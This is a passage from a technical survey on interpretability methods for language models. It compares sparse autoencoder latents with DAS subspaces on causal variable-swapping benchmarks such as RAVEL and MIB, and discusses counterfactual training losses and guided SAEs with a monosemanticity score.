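An empty mask now changes nothing, but the swap becomes weaker if the error contains part of the variable. Suppose the base has the value +10 along a country direction and the source has −10, and the SAE captures 7 units of each. A true swap gives −10. Swapping the latents and discarding the error gives −7. Swapping them and restoring the base's error gives −7 + 3 = −4, because the uncaptured part of the old country is still there. Restoring the error thus protects the other variables but weakens the swap of the one being tested. In both versions,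 the uncaptured part of the source's country never reaches the base.

### City facts in GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger discard the reconstruction error, so their scores reflect the quality of both the selected latents and the reconstruction. They tested whether masks could separate a city's country from its continent in GPT-2 Small, using RAVEL's scores for changing the target attribute (Cause) and leaving the other unchanged (Iso).

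Iso and Cause are more informative separately than as their average, the *disentangle score*. If a method's swaps change nothing, every answer that should stay the same does, so Iso is 100% and the average is at least 50%. On Nobel laureates, one of RAVEL's five types of entity, a version of the method in *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 98.8% on Iso and 2.0% on Cause, an average of 50.4%.

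GPT-2 Small recalls few such facts, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model recalled correctly. They made 1,600 swaps for each attribute and held out 20% for testing. They split the swaps at random rather than by city, so the test cities also occur in training, which makes the task easier for the SAEs.

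All four SAEs were public. OpenAI's is a top-k SAE, and Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. The research group Apollo trained the other two *end to end*, which adds a penalty to the usual loss for any change in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For one of them, the loss also penalizes changes in later layers. The comparison methods were a mask over neurons, which have no reconstruction error, and DAS.

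| Features | Disentangle score, layer 1 | Disentangle score, layer 5 | City facts kept after reconstruction, layer 1 | City facts kept after reconstruction, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94–96% | 94–96% | 100% | 100% |
| Neurons | 71–72% | 72–73% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI top-k SAE | 73% | 70% | 95% | 88–90% |
| Bloom SAE | 43–45% | 62–64% | 47–56% | 77–86% |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 52–59% | 39–44% | 0–67% | 61–84% |

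Ranges in the table cover both target attributes and, in the last row, both SAEs. DAS scored about 95% through the first seven layers, so GPT-2 Small keeps the two facts in separable subspaces. An SAE whose directions spanned those subspaces could have done as well. The best SAE did only as well as neurons. Training on the model's output did not help with separation, although the Apollo SAEs kept more facts at layer 5 than their large reconstruction errors would suggest.

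Even the neurons' 71–73% is less impressive than it looks, because the layer 1 masks came close to swapping everything or nothing. The country mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The country changed correctly in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. The continent mask swapped 12% of the neurons, kept the country in 97% of cases and changed the continent correctly in only 48%. OpenAI's SAE behaved similarly, with the country mask swapping about 70% of the active latents, so neither result identifies a small set of units that carry the country.

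At layer 1, replacing the activation with one Apollo SAE's reconstruction left the model with almost none of its city facts. Yet swaps in that SAE gave the right country more than 80% of the time, even though they pass through the same decoder. These results are hard to reconcile, so the figures for that SAE may be unreliable. All the results date from 2024 and cover only 40 cities and a small 2019 model, and their main value now is historical.

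### MIB's wider comparison

MIB repeats the comparison on larger models and more tasks. Mueller and colleagues test five ways of representing an activation: rotated directions from DAS, masked neurons, masked principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), masked SAE latents, and the whole activation. Besides RAVEL's city facts, the tasks include IOI, two-digit addition and two multiple-choice sets, MCQA and ARC. MCQA prompts state the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), while ARC consists of school science questions. In both sets, one variable is the position of the correct option. In the addition task, the variable is whether the model carries a one.

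The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies at each method's best layer, with Gemma-2-2B first and Llama-3.1-8B second. The RAVEL swaps again include cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay the same.

| Variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (RAVEL) | 85 / 83 | 71 / 80 | 70 / 74 | 72 / 72 | 62 / 62 |
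| Country (RAVEL) | 67 / 64 | 65 / 59 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 | 57 / 53 |
| Language (RAVEL) | 70 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 | 56 / 57 |
| Position (MCQA) | 93 / 91 | 84 / 73 | 81 / 74 | 65 / 65 | 77 / 68 |
| Position (ARC, easy set) | 88 / 84 | 80 / 82 | 81 / 83 | 70 / 67 | 74 / 72 |
| Carry (addition) | 35 / 65 | 43 / 58 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

DAS leads the SAE latents by 7 to 28 points in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where every mask beats DAS but none gets half the swaps right. The SAE latents never beat neurons by more than a point. Mueller and colleagues also found that the latents' performance ranged from close to the best method to close to the worst.

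As a baseline for these scores, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, swapped random subspaces the same size as those DAS uses and got about 33% on the two position variables and 26% on the carry. They also found that different versions of the MIB paper report different addition scores. The scores above are from the latest version, whose scores they reproduced with the released code.

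### Newer results

The official competition built on MIB did not narrow the gap for SAEs. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered the part on locating variables, using two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, these extensions raised the best-layer score for the country variable from 64% to 78–79%, while SAE latents scored 57%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

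A different unsupervised dictionary came much closer to DAS. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) use a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), which divides activation space into regions and describes each by its center and a few directions of variation around it. They then train a mask over these components, as MIB does for SAE latents.

| Variable and model | Masked SAE latents | Masked MFA components | DAS |
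|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2-2B | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Country, Gemma-2-2B | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Language, Gemma-2-2B | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Language, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Position (MCQA), Gemma-2-2B | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Position (MCQA), Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

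On Llama-3.1-8B's city facts, MFA comes within two points of DAS or slightly beats it, but it remains far behind on the position of the right option, perhaps because the model stores the two kinds of variable differently. When Shafran and colleagues let the mask use only the regions' centers in Gemma-2-2B, the city scores barely changed, but the position score fell from 80% to 39%. An activation's region is apparently enough to identify a continent, but the position also depends on variation within the region.

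This experiment favored MFA in two ways. Shafran and colleagues trained it on MIB's own training data, whereas public SAEs are trained on general text. They also scored it on validation data and copied the other methods' scores from the MIB paper, so a lead of a point or two over DAS is weak evidence that MFA is better.

Muratore and Mathis studied how much of the supervision in counterfactual pairs a method needs. They learn a subspace as DAS does, but take the expected answers from the model's own output on the source, so they don't need correct answers. For the MCQA position variable at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, randomly reassigning sources to bases lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. Drawing the sources only from the prompts that also served as bases lowered it by 5.6. With no list of pairs and all 383 usable prompts, they reached 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for curated pairs with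 correct answers. Variety among the sources therefore mattered more than careful pairing. The same could well hold for masks, since pairs train a latent's mask entry only when the latent's strength differs between base and source, but Muratore and Mathis did not test masks.

### Selection error and dictionary error

A mask can trail DAS because training chose the wrong latents or because no choice of latents would have been good enough. If S* is the score of the best possible set of latents in a given SAE, the gap divides into two parts:

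$$S_{\text{DAS}} - S_{\text{mask}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{DAS}} - S^{*})}_{\text{dictionary error}} + \underbrace{(S^{*} - S_{\text{mask}})}_{\text{selection error}}$$

Dictionary error includes the effects of unsuitable directions as well as poor reconstruction. Experiments measure only the total gap, which combines dictionary error and selection error, because separating them would require trying every possible set of features. If mask training always found the best set, the whole gap would be dictionary error, and better selection could not reduce it.

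The results so far suggest that dictionary error is substantial. OpenAI's SAE kept 95% of the city facts at layer 1 but trailed DAS by more than 20 points, so poor reconstruction can explain only a small part of that gap. The rest must come from the dictionary's directions or the feature selection. Shafran and colleagues got much better results with the same kind of mask on another dictionary, which suggests that selection is not the only cause.

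On both position variables in MIB, the SAE latents scored below a swap of the whole activation, by as much as 12 points. A mask that selected every latent would come close to that swap's score if the reconstruction were accurate. The lower score means that either the reconstruction lost something important or mask training produced a set that performs worse than using all the latents.

Selection error could still be large in some cases. MCQA has only 110 training examples, too few to set thousands of separate mask entries reliably. Principal components also sometimes scored below the whole-activation swap. For the answer token in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, they scored 76% at the best layer, compared with 99% for the whole activation. A complete set of principal components loses no information, so unless the researchers dropped some, the mask caused this gap.

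The result also depends on which SAE the researcher tests. A wider SAE may contain directions that a narrower one lacks, but its mask has more entries to fit with the same pairs, and it may split one variable among many rarely active latents. Scores also vary by layer, and the Bloom SAE's rose from about 44% at layer 1 to 63% at layer 5. Training data may matter most, since SAEs trained on IOI sentences came close to a supervised dictionary on the IOI task while SAEs trained on general text did not. A low score for one public SAE is therefore weak evidence about what sparse dictionaries can do in principle.

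DAS is also an imperfect upper bound. Muratore and Mathis note that the published DAS scores came from training with less data and fewer steps than their own method used. With both matched, the two methods performed about equally. Sun and colleagues improved on DAS by letting a second network choose the token positions and adapt the subspace, which raised the average RAVEL score on Llama3-8B from 76.0% to 84.7%. The true gap could therefore be larger than MIB's figures show.

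It could also be smaller, because DAS trains its directions on the model's output and may find some that change the answer more than the real variable does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines CausalGym, a benchmark that measures the size of an intervention's effect. On this benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes everything DAS could have transferred. After the score on a control task with arbitrary labels was subtracted, DAS was no better than the full swap at seven of nine model sizes. RAVEL and MIB count correct answers, so their scores would not show this exaggeration.

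Adding a known solution to the candidate latents would measure selection error more directly. A researcher could remove the DAS subspace from the activations, encode the remainder with the SAE, and include the DAS coordinates as extra latents in mask training. If training reliably selected those coordinates and excluded irrelevant latents, selection would be working, and closing the gap would require changing the dictionary, for instance by also training its directions on the swaps.

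## Putting a counterfactual loss into dictionary training

A mask can only select from the directions an SAE has already learned. To change those directions, a researcher could add the counterfactual swap loss to the SAE's training, so that the dictionary learns both to reconstruct activations and to support swaps. As of December 2026, no published dictionary for a language model appears to combine reconstruction, sparsity and a loss on the changed answers. Several methods come close, and their results help with the design.

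### The joint objective

The full loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert f(a)\rVert_1\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(b,s,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\text{model's output from }\tilde a,\;y\big)\Big]$$

where the swapped activation is

$$\tilde a = a_b + \sum_{j\in S}\big(f_j(a_s)-f_j(a_b)\big)\,d_j$$

The first average runs over activations from ordinary text, as in any SAE. The second runs over base and source pairs for which the researcher knows the answer y that the model should give after the swap. S is the set of latents assigned to the variable. Locating several variables requires a separate S and separate pairs for each.

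### One training step

Suppose S is meant to hold a city's country, the base prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the source prompt mentions Tokyo. The expected answer is then "Japan".

1. Record a_b at "Paris" and a_s at "Tokyo", encode both, and copy the strengths of the latents in S from Tokyo to Paris.
2. Decode the result and add Paris's reconstruction error, a_b − â_b. This gives the ã above, because everything outside S cancels.
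3. Run the remaining layers from ã and compute the cross-entropy with "Japan".
4. Backpropagate through those frozen layers to the dictionary, add the gradients of the reconstruction and sparsity terms from a batch of ordinary text, and update the encoder and decoder.

Because step 2 adds the error back, the swap loss directly trains only the latents in S. If g is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to ã, the direction of latent j in S receives the gradient (f_j(a_s) − f_j(a_b))g. A latent outside S receives none, because its contributions to the reconstruction and the error cancel. These free latents change only indirectly, by reconstructing whatever the assigned latents leave over. If the code treats the restored error as a constant during backpropagation, the contributions no longer cancel in the gradient, which then pushes every active free latent towards producing "Japan".

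Leaving out the reconstruction error gives the free latents a meaningful gradient, because the model then depends on them for everything the swap should preserve. But it also makes the swap loss partly a measure of reconstruction quality.

Most of the extra compute comes from steps 3 and 4. Ordinary SAE training never runs the language model once its activations are on disk. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million saved activations in under an hour on a single GPU. A swap needs a forward and a backward pass through all the layers above the dictionary.

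An SAE with d = 2,000 and m = 16,000 has 64 million weights. Training it takes about six operations per weight, or 0.4 billion for each activation. Suppose the model has a billion weights above the chosen layer. These are frozen and need no gradients of their own, so they take about four operations each per token. If ten tokens remain to be processed, a swap takes 40 billion operations, about as many as ordinary training on 100 activations. Adding one swap for every 100 activations would roughly double the total computation, which is manageable, but adding one for every activation would multiply it by about 100.

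### A worked example

Suppose each activation vector has two entries. Attribute A sets the first to +3 or −3, and attribute B independently sets the second to +1 or −1. The model's answer depends only on the sign of B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let latents take negative strengths, ignore sparsity for now, and use the share of failed swaps as the supervised loss.

A dictionary with only one latent cannot fully capture both A and B. A latent along A's axis omits B, which gives a squared error of 1. Swapping this latent never changes B, so the model still gives the base's answer, which is right only when the base and source share a value of B. The model's answer is therefore wrong on half of random swaps. A latent along B's axis gives the right answer on every swap but has a squared error of 9.

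| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Failed swaps | Total loss, λ = 8 | Total loss, λ = 16 | Total loss, λ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, keeps A | 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| One latent, keeps B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Two latents, one per attribute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the two single-latent dictionaries, B wins only when λ exceeds 16. Below that, training would keep the attribute the model ignores.

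The threshold of 16 depends on the scale of the activations and the choice of loss. Doubling all the activations would quadruple the reconstruction errors and raise the threshold to 64. With cross-entropy, the loss is exactly c higher for a failed swap than for a successful one, where c is the model's log-odds for the right answer, so the threshold becomes 16/c. For a model that is 98% confident, c and the threshold are both about 4.

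A swap loss can go wrong by favouring a single latent that points between the axes. Tilting the latent 9.5 degrees from A's axis towards B's raises the error only to about 1.2 and lowers the failure rate from 1/2 to 3/8. The gain comes from pairs in which A and B change in the same direction, where the large change in A also moves B enough to flip its sign. For λ between about 2 and 20, this mixed latent beats a latent along either axis.

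With two latents, reconstruction and swaps no longer conflict, because a dictionary with one latent per attribute has no reconstruction error and no swap failures. Restoring the sparsity penalty introduces a smaller conflict. Two latents along the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) also reconstruct perfectly, because every activation is a multiple of one of them. Their total strength per activation is √10, or about 3.2, compared with 4 for the dictionary with separate attributes, so the ordinary SAE loss is lower for latents that stand for combinations of A and B. Swapping one of these latents fails half the time (if an undecided output counts as a failure), so with the swap loss added, the total loss is lower for separate attributes once λ exceeds about 1.7α.

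Real SAEs have thousands of latents but use only a few per input, so both conflicts can still arise. The earlier results on GPT-2 Small, where SAEs missed most of the subject names and captured slightly stronger features instead, look like an example of the first conflict.

### Choosing latents and pairs

The simplest choice for S is a block of latents reserved in advance. One latent may be enough for a variable with two values, but a variable such as country probably needs more, since a single direction would place every country on one line. Sun and colleagues used subspaces of 128 dimensions, out of 4,096, for the attributes in RAVEL. A researcher could instead learn a mask together with the dictionary, which avoids guessing the size of the block, but the mask would have to change as the latents change meaning during training.

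Reserved latents can also fail to start learning because, like mask entries, they get no gradient from a swap when they are inactive on both inputs. Initializing the block with directions that DAS has found should make this less likely.

The pairs need to include prompts whose answer should stay the same after a swap. This matters even more for a trainable dictionary than for a mask, because training could move most of the activation into the reserved block. Every swap that should change the answer would then succeed, even though the block would not isolate anything.

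Sometimes the expected answer has to be worked out from a causal model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies a version of DAS to the language model Alpaca, uses a task about whether an amount of money lies within a bracket. The base has the amount 1.50 and the bracket 2.50 to 7.50, and the source has the amount 9.50 and the bracket 3.50 to 8.50. The variable under test is whether the amount is above the lower limit. Moving this variable's value from the source into the base should produce "Yes", although the correct answer to both original prompts is "No".

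The inputs that the pairs cover also matter. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r" from three conditions. At one location, DAS appeared to find the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. But the swaps worked mainly on inputs where p and q were not both true, which makes the answer equal to r. A dictionary trained mostly on such inputs could learn a latent for r that looks like a latent for the final answer.

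### The weight and the schedule

If λ is too small, the supervised term has no effect on what the dictionary keeps. A large λ causes a subtler problem, which *Whose Effect Is It?* describes for DAS. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the model gives the expected answer with certainty, so the loss keeps falling as the swap's effect grows, even after that effect matches what the source's true value would produce.

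In the two-latent example, suppose the model is 88% confident when B is at its natural value. With λ = 10, the total loss is lowest when the dictionary overstates B by about a third. After a swap, the model is 97% confident, although no natural activation makes it that confident. The reconstruction term limits the exaggeration, which is an advantage over DAS, but doesn't remove it.

One remedy is to replace the single right answer with the model's own probabilities on the source prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes a variant of DAS that does this and calls the resulting signal weaker but more faithful. Another remedy is to give the swapped activation ã a target as well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* combines the DAS loss with a penalty on the distance between ã and vectors that encode the values the swap should have produced. This should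 discourage swaps that work only by creating activations the model never produces naturally.

The best evidence on scheduling comes from a dictionary with labelled latents. Yang and colleagues found that starting with a stage of ordinary SAE training lowered the final reconstruction loss by 38% and the sparsity loss by 92%, while accuracy on held-out labels fell slightly, from 97.0% to 95.4%. Sun and colleagues also delay their secondary loss, raising its weight linearly from 0 to 1.5 starting halfway through training. A swap loss may behave differently, because in the worked example an unsupervised first stage would learn the two mixed directions and the second stage would have to undo them.

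### Preserving an output and changing it

A loss that preserves the model's output is easier to use because it needs no pairs or expected answers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) replaces the reconstruction error with

$$L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \varphi\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where y is the model's normal output distribution, ŷ is its output when the reconstruction replaces the activation, φ is the sparsity weight, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the worked example, this loss would make a single latent keep B, since leaving out A doesn't affect the answer. It therefore helps a dictionary to keep small but important variables.

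It doesn't separate those variables from each other, because apart from the sparsity penalty it depends on the latents only through the reconstruction â. For any invertible matrix R, replacing the strengths f with Rf and the decoder W_dec with W_dec R⁻¹ leaves both â and the output unchanged. Suppose the model uses both A and B. A dictionary with one latent per attribute and one with mixed directions both reconstruct the activation exactly, so both preserve the output, and the sparsity penalty favors the mixed one. A swap distinguishes the two dictionaries because it combines strengths from two inputs, and the result depends on which latent holds which attribute. Consistent with this argument, Chaudhary and Geiger found that their two SAEs trained end to end were no better than ordinary ones at separating a city's country from its continent.

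### The nearest published objective

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) has the closest match to the proposed loss. It trains SAEs with a "causal" term as well as reconstruction and sparsity terms, but the models it studies are two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages, one of them a small fragment of English grammar.

They first trained SAEs without the causal term. Some latents were active only on adjectives, yet setting such a latent to values across its whole range had essentially no visible effect on the text the model generated. The causal term pairs each token with the token in the same sequence whose latent vector is nearest. If l₁ and l₂ are the two latent vectors and h is everything from the decoder to the model's output scores, the loss is

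$$L_{caus} = \big\lVert h(\rho l_1 + (1-\rho) l_2) - \big(\rho\,h(l_1) + (1-\rho)\,h(l_2)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

with ρ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Blending the latents should thus blend the outputs in the same proportion. With this term, the adjective latent had a predictable effect and made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires. The generated sentences, however, quickly became ungrammatical once the latent shifted the mix of words appreciably.

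Unlike a counterfactual swap, this loss blends the entire latent vector, so it doesn't tie any latent to a particular variable, and its target comes from the model's own outputs rather than from a hypothesis about the right answer. It also rewards linearity. If h were linear, the loss would be zero for every dictionary, including one that mixes all its variables. Menon and colleagues recognize this bias and use it to explain their results. The method found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors in this grammar don't depend on context. It found none for nouns, whose successors do depend on context, and none in the two artificial languages that require counting or matching brackets. They call the work a proof of concept.

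### Swap losses without a dictionary

Other methods train on changed answers but learn only the part of the activation that they swap. In Sun and colleagues' HyperDAS, a network uses a description such as "the country of a city" to choose token positions and adapt the subspace. The loss is the cross-entropy after the swap plus a weighted sparsity term. Unlike an SAE's penalty, this term applies to the pairing of tokens between the two prompts, and it discourages the network from matching one source token with several base tokens. The loss has no reconstruction term, so HyperDAS cannot reveal variables that nobody described.

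Sun and colleagues also worry that such a powerful network could inject new information into the model. It has access to both prompts and the description of the attribute, so they hide part of the base prompt from it to rule out a trivial solution. An SAE's encoder receives only one activation at a time, so it cannot inject information in this way.

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the linear subspace with a learned invertible map, swaps chosen coordinates and maps back. This would remove one weakness of SAE swaps, because an invertible map has no reconstruction error. However, the method learns features for a named target rather than a sparse dictionary.

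Muratore and Mathis's method takes its targets from the frozen model. The researcher writes a *semantic program*, which consists of a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the list holds the four option labels in order, and the rule is that the base's answer takes the position of the source's answer. Suppose the model gives the second label a probability of 70% on the source and the other three 5% each. These probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, so the target for the base is 82% on its own second label and 6% on each of the others.

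Their ablation separates two things that a counterfactual dataset normally provides together: the choice of pairs and the right answers. They used the position variable from MCQA at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, with the same prompts in all four conditions. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy.

| How sources and bases are paired | Trained on the model's own probabilities | Trained on the correct answer |
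|---|---|---|
| Curated pairs | 89.94% | 91.40% |
| Same prompts, sources reassigned at random | 89.87% | 90.06% |

Curated pairing thus helps only when the target is the correct answer, and even then the gain is modest, given that scores vary by 0.5 to 0.9 points between random seeds. A varied set of sources matters more, so one could probably create the swaps for a hybrid dictionary by shuffling a large pool of prompts, which would make the supervised term much easier to prepare.

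The model's own answers can be a better training target than the correct ones. Gemma-2-2B answers about 80% of ARC science questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis looked at test pairs whose source question the model gets wrong, where a faithful swap should transfer the wrong answer. This happened in 85.9% of cases after training on the model's probabilities, 79.3% after training on its top answer alone, and 72.1% after training on the correct answers. Correct answers describe the task rather than the model's internal state, which is what a swap is meant to move. Training on correct answers is still slightly better for a high benchmark score, at 71.5% compared with 70.0%.

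The approach has limits. On RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, it scored below DAS for every model and variable tested. For the carry in addition, listing the possible answers already requires solving the sum.

The same work gives indirect evidence for training with several aims at once. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace together with a small controller that sets the variable to a requested value without a source prompt. On the multiple-choice task, the model then gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% when they added the same kind of controller to a DAS subspace that was already trained. But reconstruction is a much broader aim than control, so joint training could be harder for a dictionary.

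### Separating variables without swaps

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) replaces expected answers with behaviour labels. In its running example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model tends to say yes for lawyers and no for painters, and for occupations in between its answer depends on gender. This gives four groups of inputs, and the researcher can obtain them by clustering the model's probabilities. The method should then identify occupation and gender as the concepts that explain the groups, without labels for either.

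It learns an encoder τ from the model's final layer to a few units. One loss trains the units to predict the behaviour group. The other assumes that some inputs in two different groups differ in just one concept. For groups k and l, it looks for a pair of inputs that makes

$$\lVert \tau(a_l) - \tau(a_k) - \delta_{kl}\rVert^2$$

small, where δ_kl is a learned vector with a single nonzero entry. Taken together, these vectors must cover every unit.

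Goyal and colleagues prove that if behaviour depends on the concepts through a log-linear rule, the prediction loss alone recovers the concepts up to an affine transformation. The units could still be mixtures of concepts, since the predictor can undo any invertible mixing. If every concept is also the only difference between some pair of groups, they prove that the two losses together recover the concepts up to order and scale, because with mixed units a change in one concept would change several units.

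On synthetic data with two factors and linear mixing, the learned units had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true factors, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder and 0.60 for an autoencoder with an added prediction loss. With three factors and the hardest nonlinear mixing, the advantage shrank. The learned units reached 0.89, the autoencoder 0.78, and the autoencoder with the prediction loss 0.86. The baselines retained all the information about the factors in nearly every case, but their units mixed the factors. Goyal and colleagues also report outperforming SAEs, though this comparison favors their method because it receives behaviour labels and has to represent only the concepts that explain them.

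The main weakness is the assumption about single-concept changes, which a researcher cannot check when the concepts are unknown. Computing the loss also never involves running the language model on an altered activation. "Interchange" in the definitions refers to the supposed high-level model, so the learned units would still need a swap test in the network itself.

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level causal model as well. They assume that many low-level variables, such as neurons, share the same causes and effects. For instance, if three neurons each influence the same three others, one hidden factor with three incoming and three outgoing arrows can replace the nine direct arrows. They prove that such factors form a valid causal abstraction, meaning that interventions on the neurons and on the factors have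 matching effects. The factors can be recovered uniquely only if each has some neurons that influence no other factor and some that no other factor influences. The researchers test the method on simulated systems and inspect what it finds in a network trained on arithmetic. The method addresses a swap loss's need for a hypothesis, but it doesn't produce a sparse dictionary.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, do train a sparse autoencoder on pairs. Its input is the *difference* between two activations, δ = a_s − a_b. The pairs need no labels and may differ in several unknown concepts, as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" do. With an encoder r and a decoder q, training solves

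$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta))\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_1 \le \beta$$

where β limits the average size of the code. Everything the two inputs share cancels in the difference, so the autoencoder has to explain only what changed.

The worked example shows why this can help. If some pairs change only A and others only B, the differences are (±6, 0) and (0, ±2). These lie on the two axes, so the sparsest dictionary now has one latent per attribute. If A and B always change together, the differences are multiples of (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the sparsest dictionary again uses the mixed directions.

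Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale under conditions that rule out the second case. For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others. The model must also encode concepts linearly, the directions of the changing concepts must be linearly independent, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. The proof limits the number of active latents to the true average number of changed concepts. In practice, they limit the sum of strengths instead, as in the formula above, and the true average for real text is unknown. They still report that their autoencoders outperformed both SAEs and steering methods with more supervision in many settings on real language data.

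Of these methods, the shift autoencoder comes closest to unsupervised discovery, because it can find concepts that nobody named. But it misses any concept that never changes within a pair, and its loss doesn't test whether the model uses the directions it finds. A swap loss on the same pairs could test this, using the frozen model's own outputs as targets wherever a simple rule gives the expected answer.

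## Reserving latents for labelled concepts

Concept labels are simpler to use than swaps. Guided SAE and AlignSAE, both from 2025, train some latents as concept slots using labels and leave the others free. The slots detect labelled concepts much better than any single latent in the ordinary SAEs trained alongside them. Changing the model's output through a slot is harder, and in AlignSAE it failed almost completely without an extra loss that discourages the free latents from tracking the slot's concept.

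### Guided SAE

Härle and colleagues built Guided SAE (G-SAE) mainly for Llama 3 8B, using activations from after its 3rd or 11th layer. The dictionary has 24,576 latents. Its encoder keeps the 2,048 largest values and passes them through a sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$h = W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(h)\big)$$

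A strength near 1 means the concept is present, and a strength near 0 means it is absent. As written, the formula gives every unselected latent a strength of 0.5, because top-k sets it to 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. A working version has to keep those latents at zero. Even then the representation is only loosely sparse, because 2,048 latents are active, half the number of entries in the activation.

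For c labelled concepts, the first c latents are the slots. The *conditioning loss* compares each slot's strength f_i with its label y_i, which is 1 or 0:

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\Big[y_i\log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\Big]$$

With a single concept, a slot value of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the concept is present and 2.30 if it is absent. Each concept has a separate yes-or-no label, so a text can be both toxic and Shakespearean. Training adds this conditioning loss, with equal weight, to the reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the activation. In earlier trials, giving the conditioning loss more weight made the slots clearer but reconstruction slightly worse.

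An SAE processes one token at a time, but many labels describe a whole text. RealToxicityPrompts, one of the three datasets, gives each text a toxicity score, which the researchers convert to a yes-or-no label with a cutoff of 0.5. The second dataset pairs lines from Shakespeare with modern versions. The third marks single words with 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. Where only the text has a label, all its tokens get that label, so "the" counts as toxic in a toxic sentence. Härle and colleagues expect this noise to average out, because "the" is also common in harmless sentences. If the activation at "the" contained nothing about its context, and toxic and harmless texts were equally common, the slot would learn to output 0.5 for that token. Activations do contain context, so the slot can predict the text's label more accurately than that.

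### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent is *monosemantic* if it responds to only one concept. Härle and colleagues introduce the *Feature Monosemanticity Score* (FMS) to measure this. Its three components all come from decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of thresholds to individual latents. Here, the trees separate texts with the concept from texts without it.

The first ingredient is acc₀, the accuracy of the single best latent. The researchers then delete the best p latents, train new trees and record the accuracy of the best one left, acc_p. If one latent held the whole concept, accuracy would drop to 50%, the level of guessing:

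$$\mathrm{FMS}_{local}@p = 2\,(\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}_p)$$

They also let the first tree grow until it is almost perfect, which takes n steps, and record its accuracy at each step. The more the additional latents help, the lower the next score:

$$\mathrm{FMS}_{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}^{cum}_i - \mathrm{acc}_0\big)$$

For one concept, the overall score is

$$\mathrm{FMS}@p = \mathrm{acc}_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{local}@p + \mathrm{FMS}_{global}}{2}$$

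and the researchers average it over concepts.

For the public Llama 3 SAE mentioned at the start, acc₀ is 0.75 and acc₁ is 0.70, so the local score is 0.10. The global score is 0.79, which gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79)/2 = 0.33. The published figure is 0.34, which matches the average of the SAE's scores on the three datasets (0.42 for toxicity, 0.37 for Shakespeare and 0.24 for privacy).

A low FMS is easy to misread because a dictionary with a fairly good best latent can score almost the same as one whose latents carry no information about the concept. In the latter case, every accuracy would be 0.5, the local score 0 and the global score 1, for an FMS of 0.25. The accuracies and the local and global scores are therefore more informative than the FMS alone.

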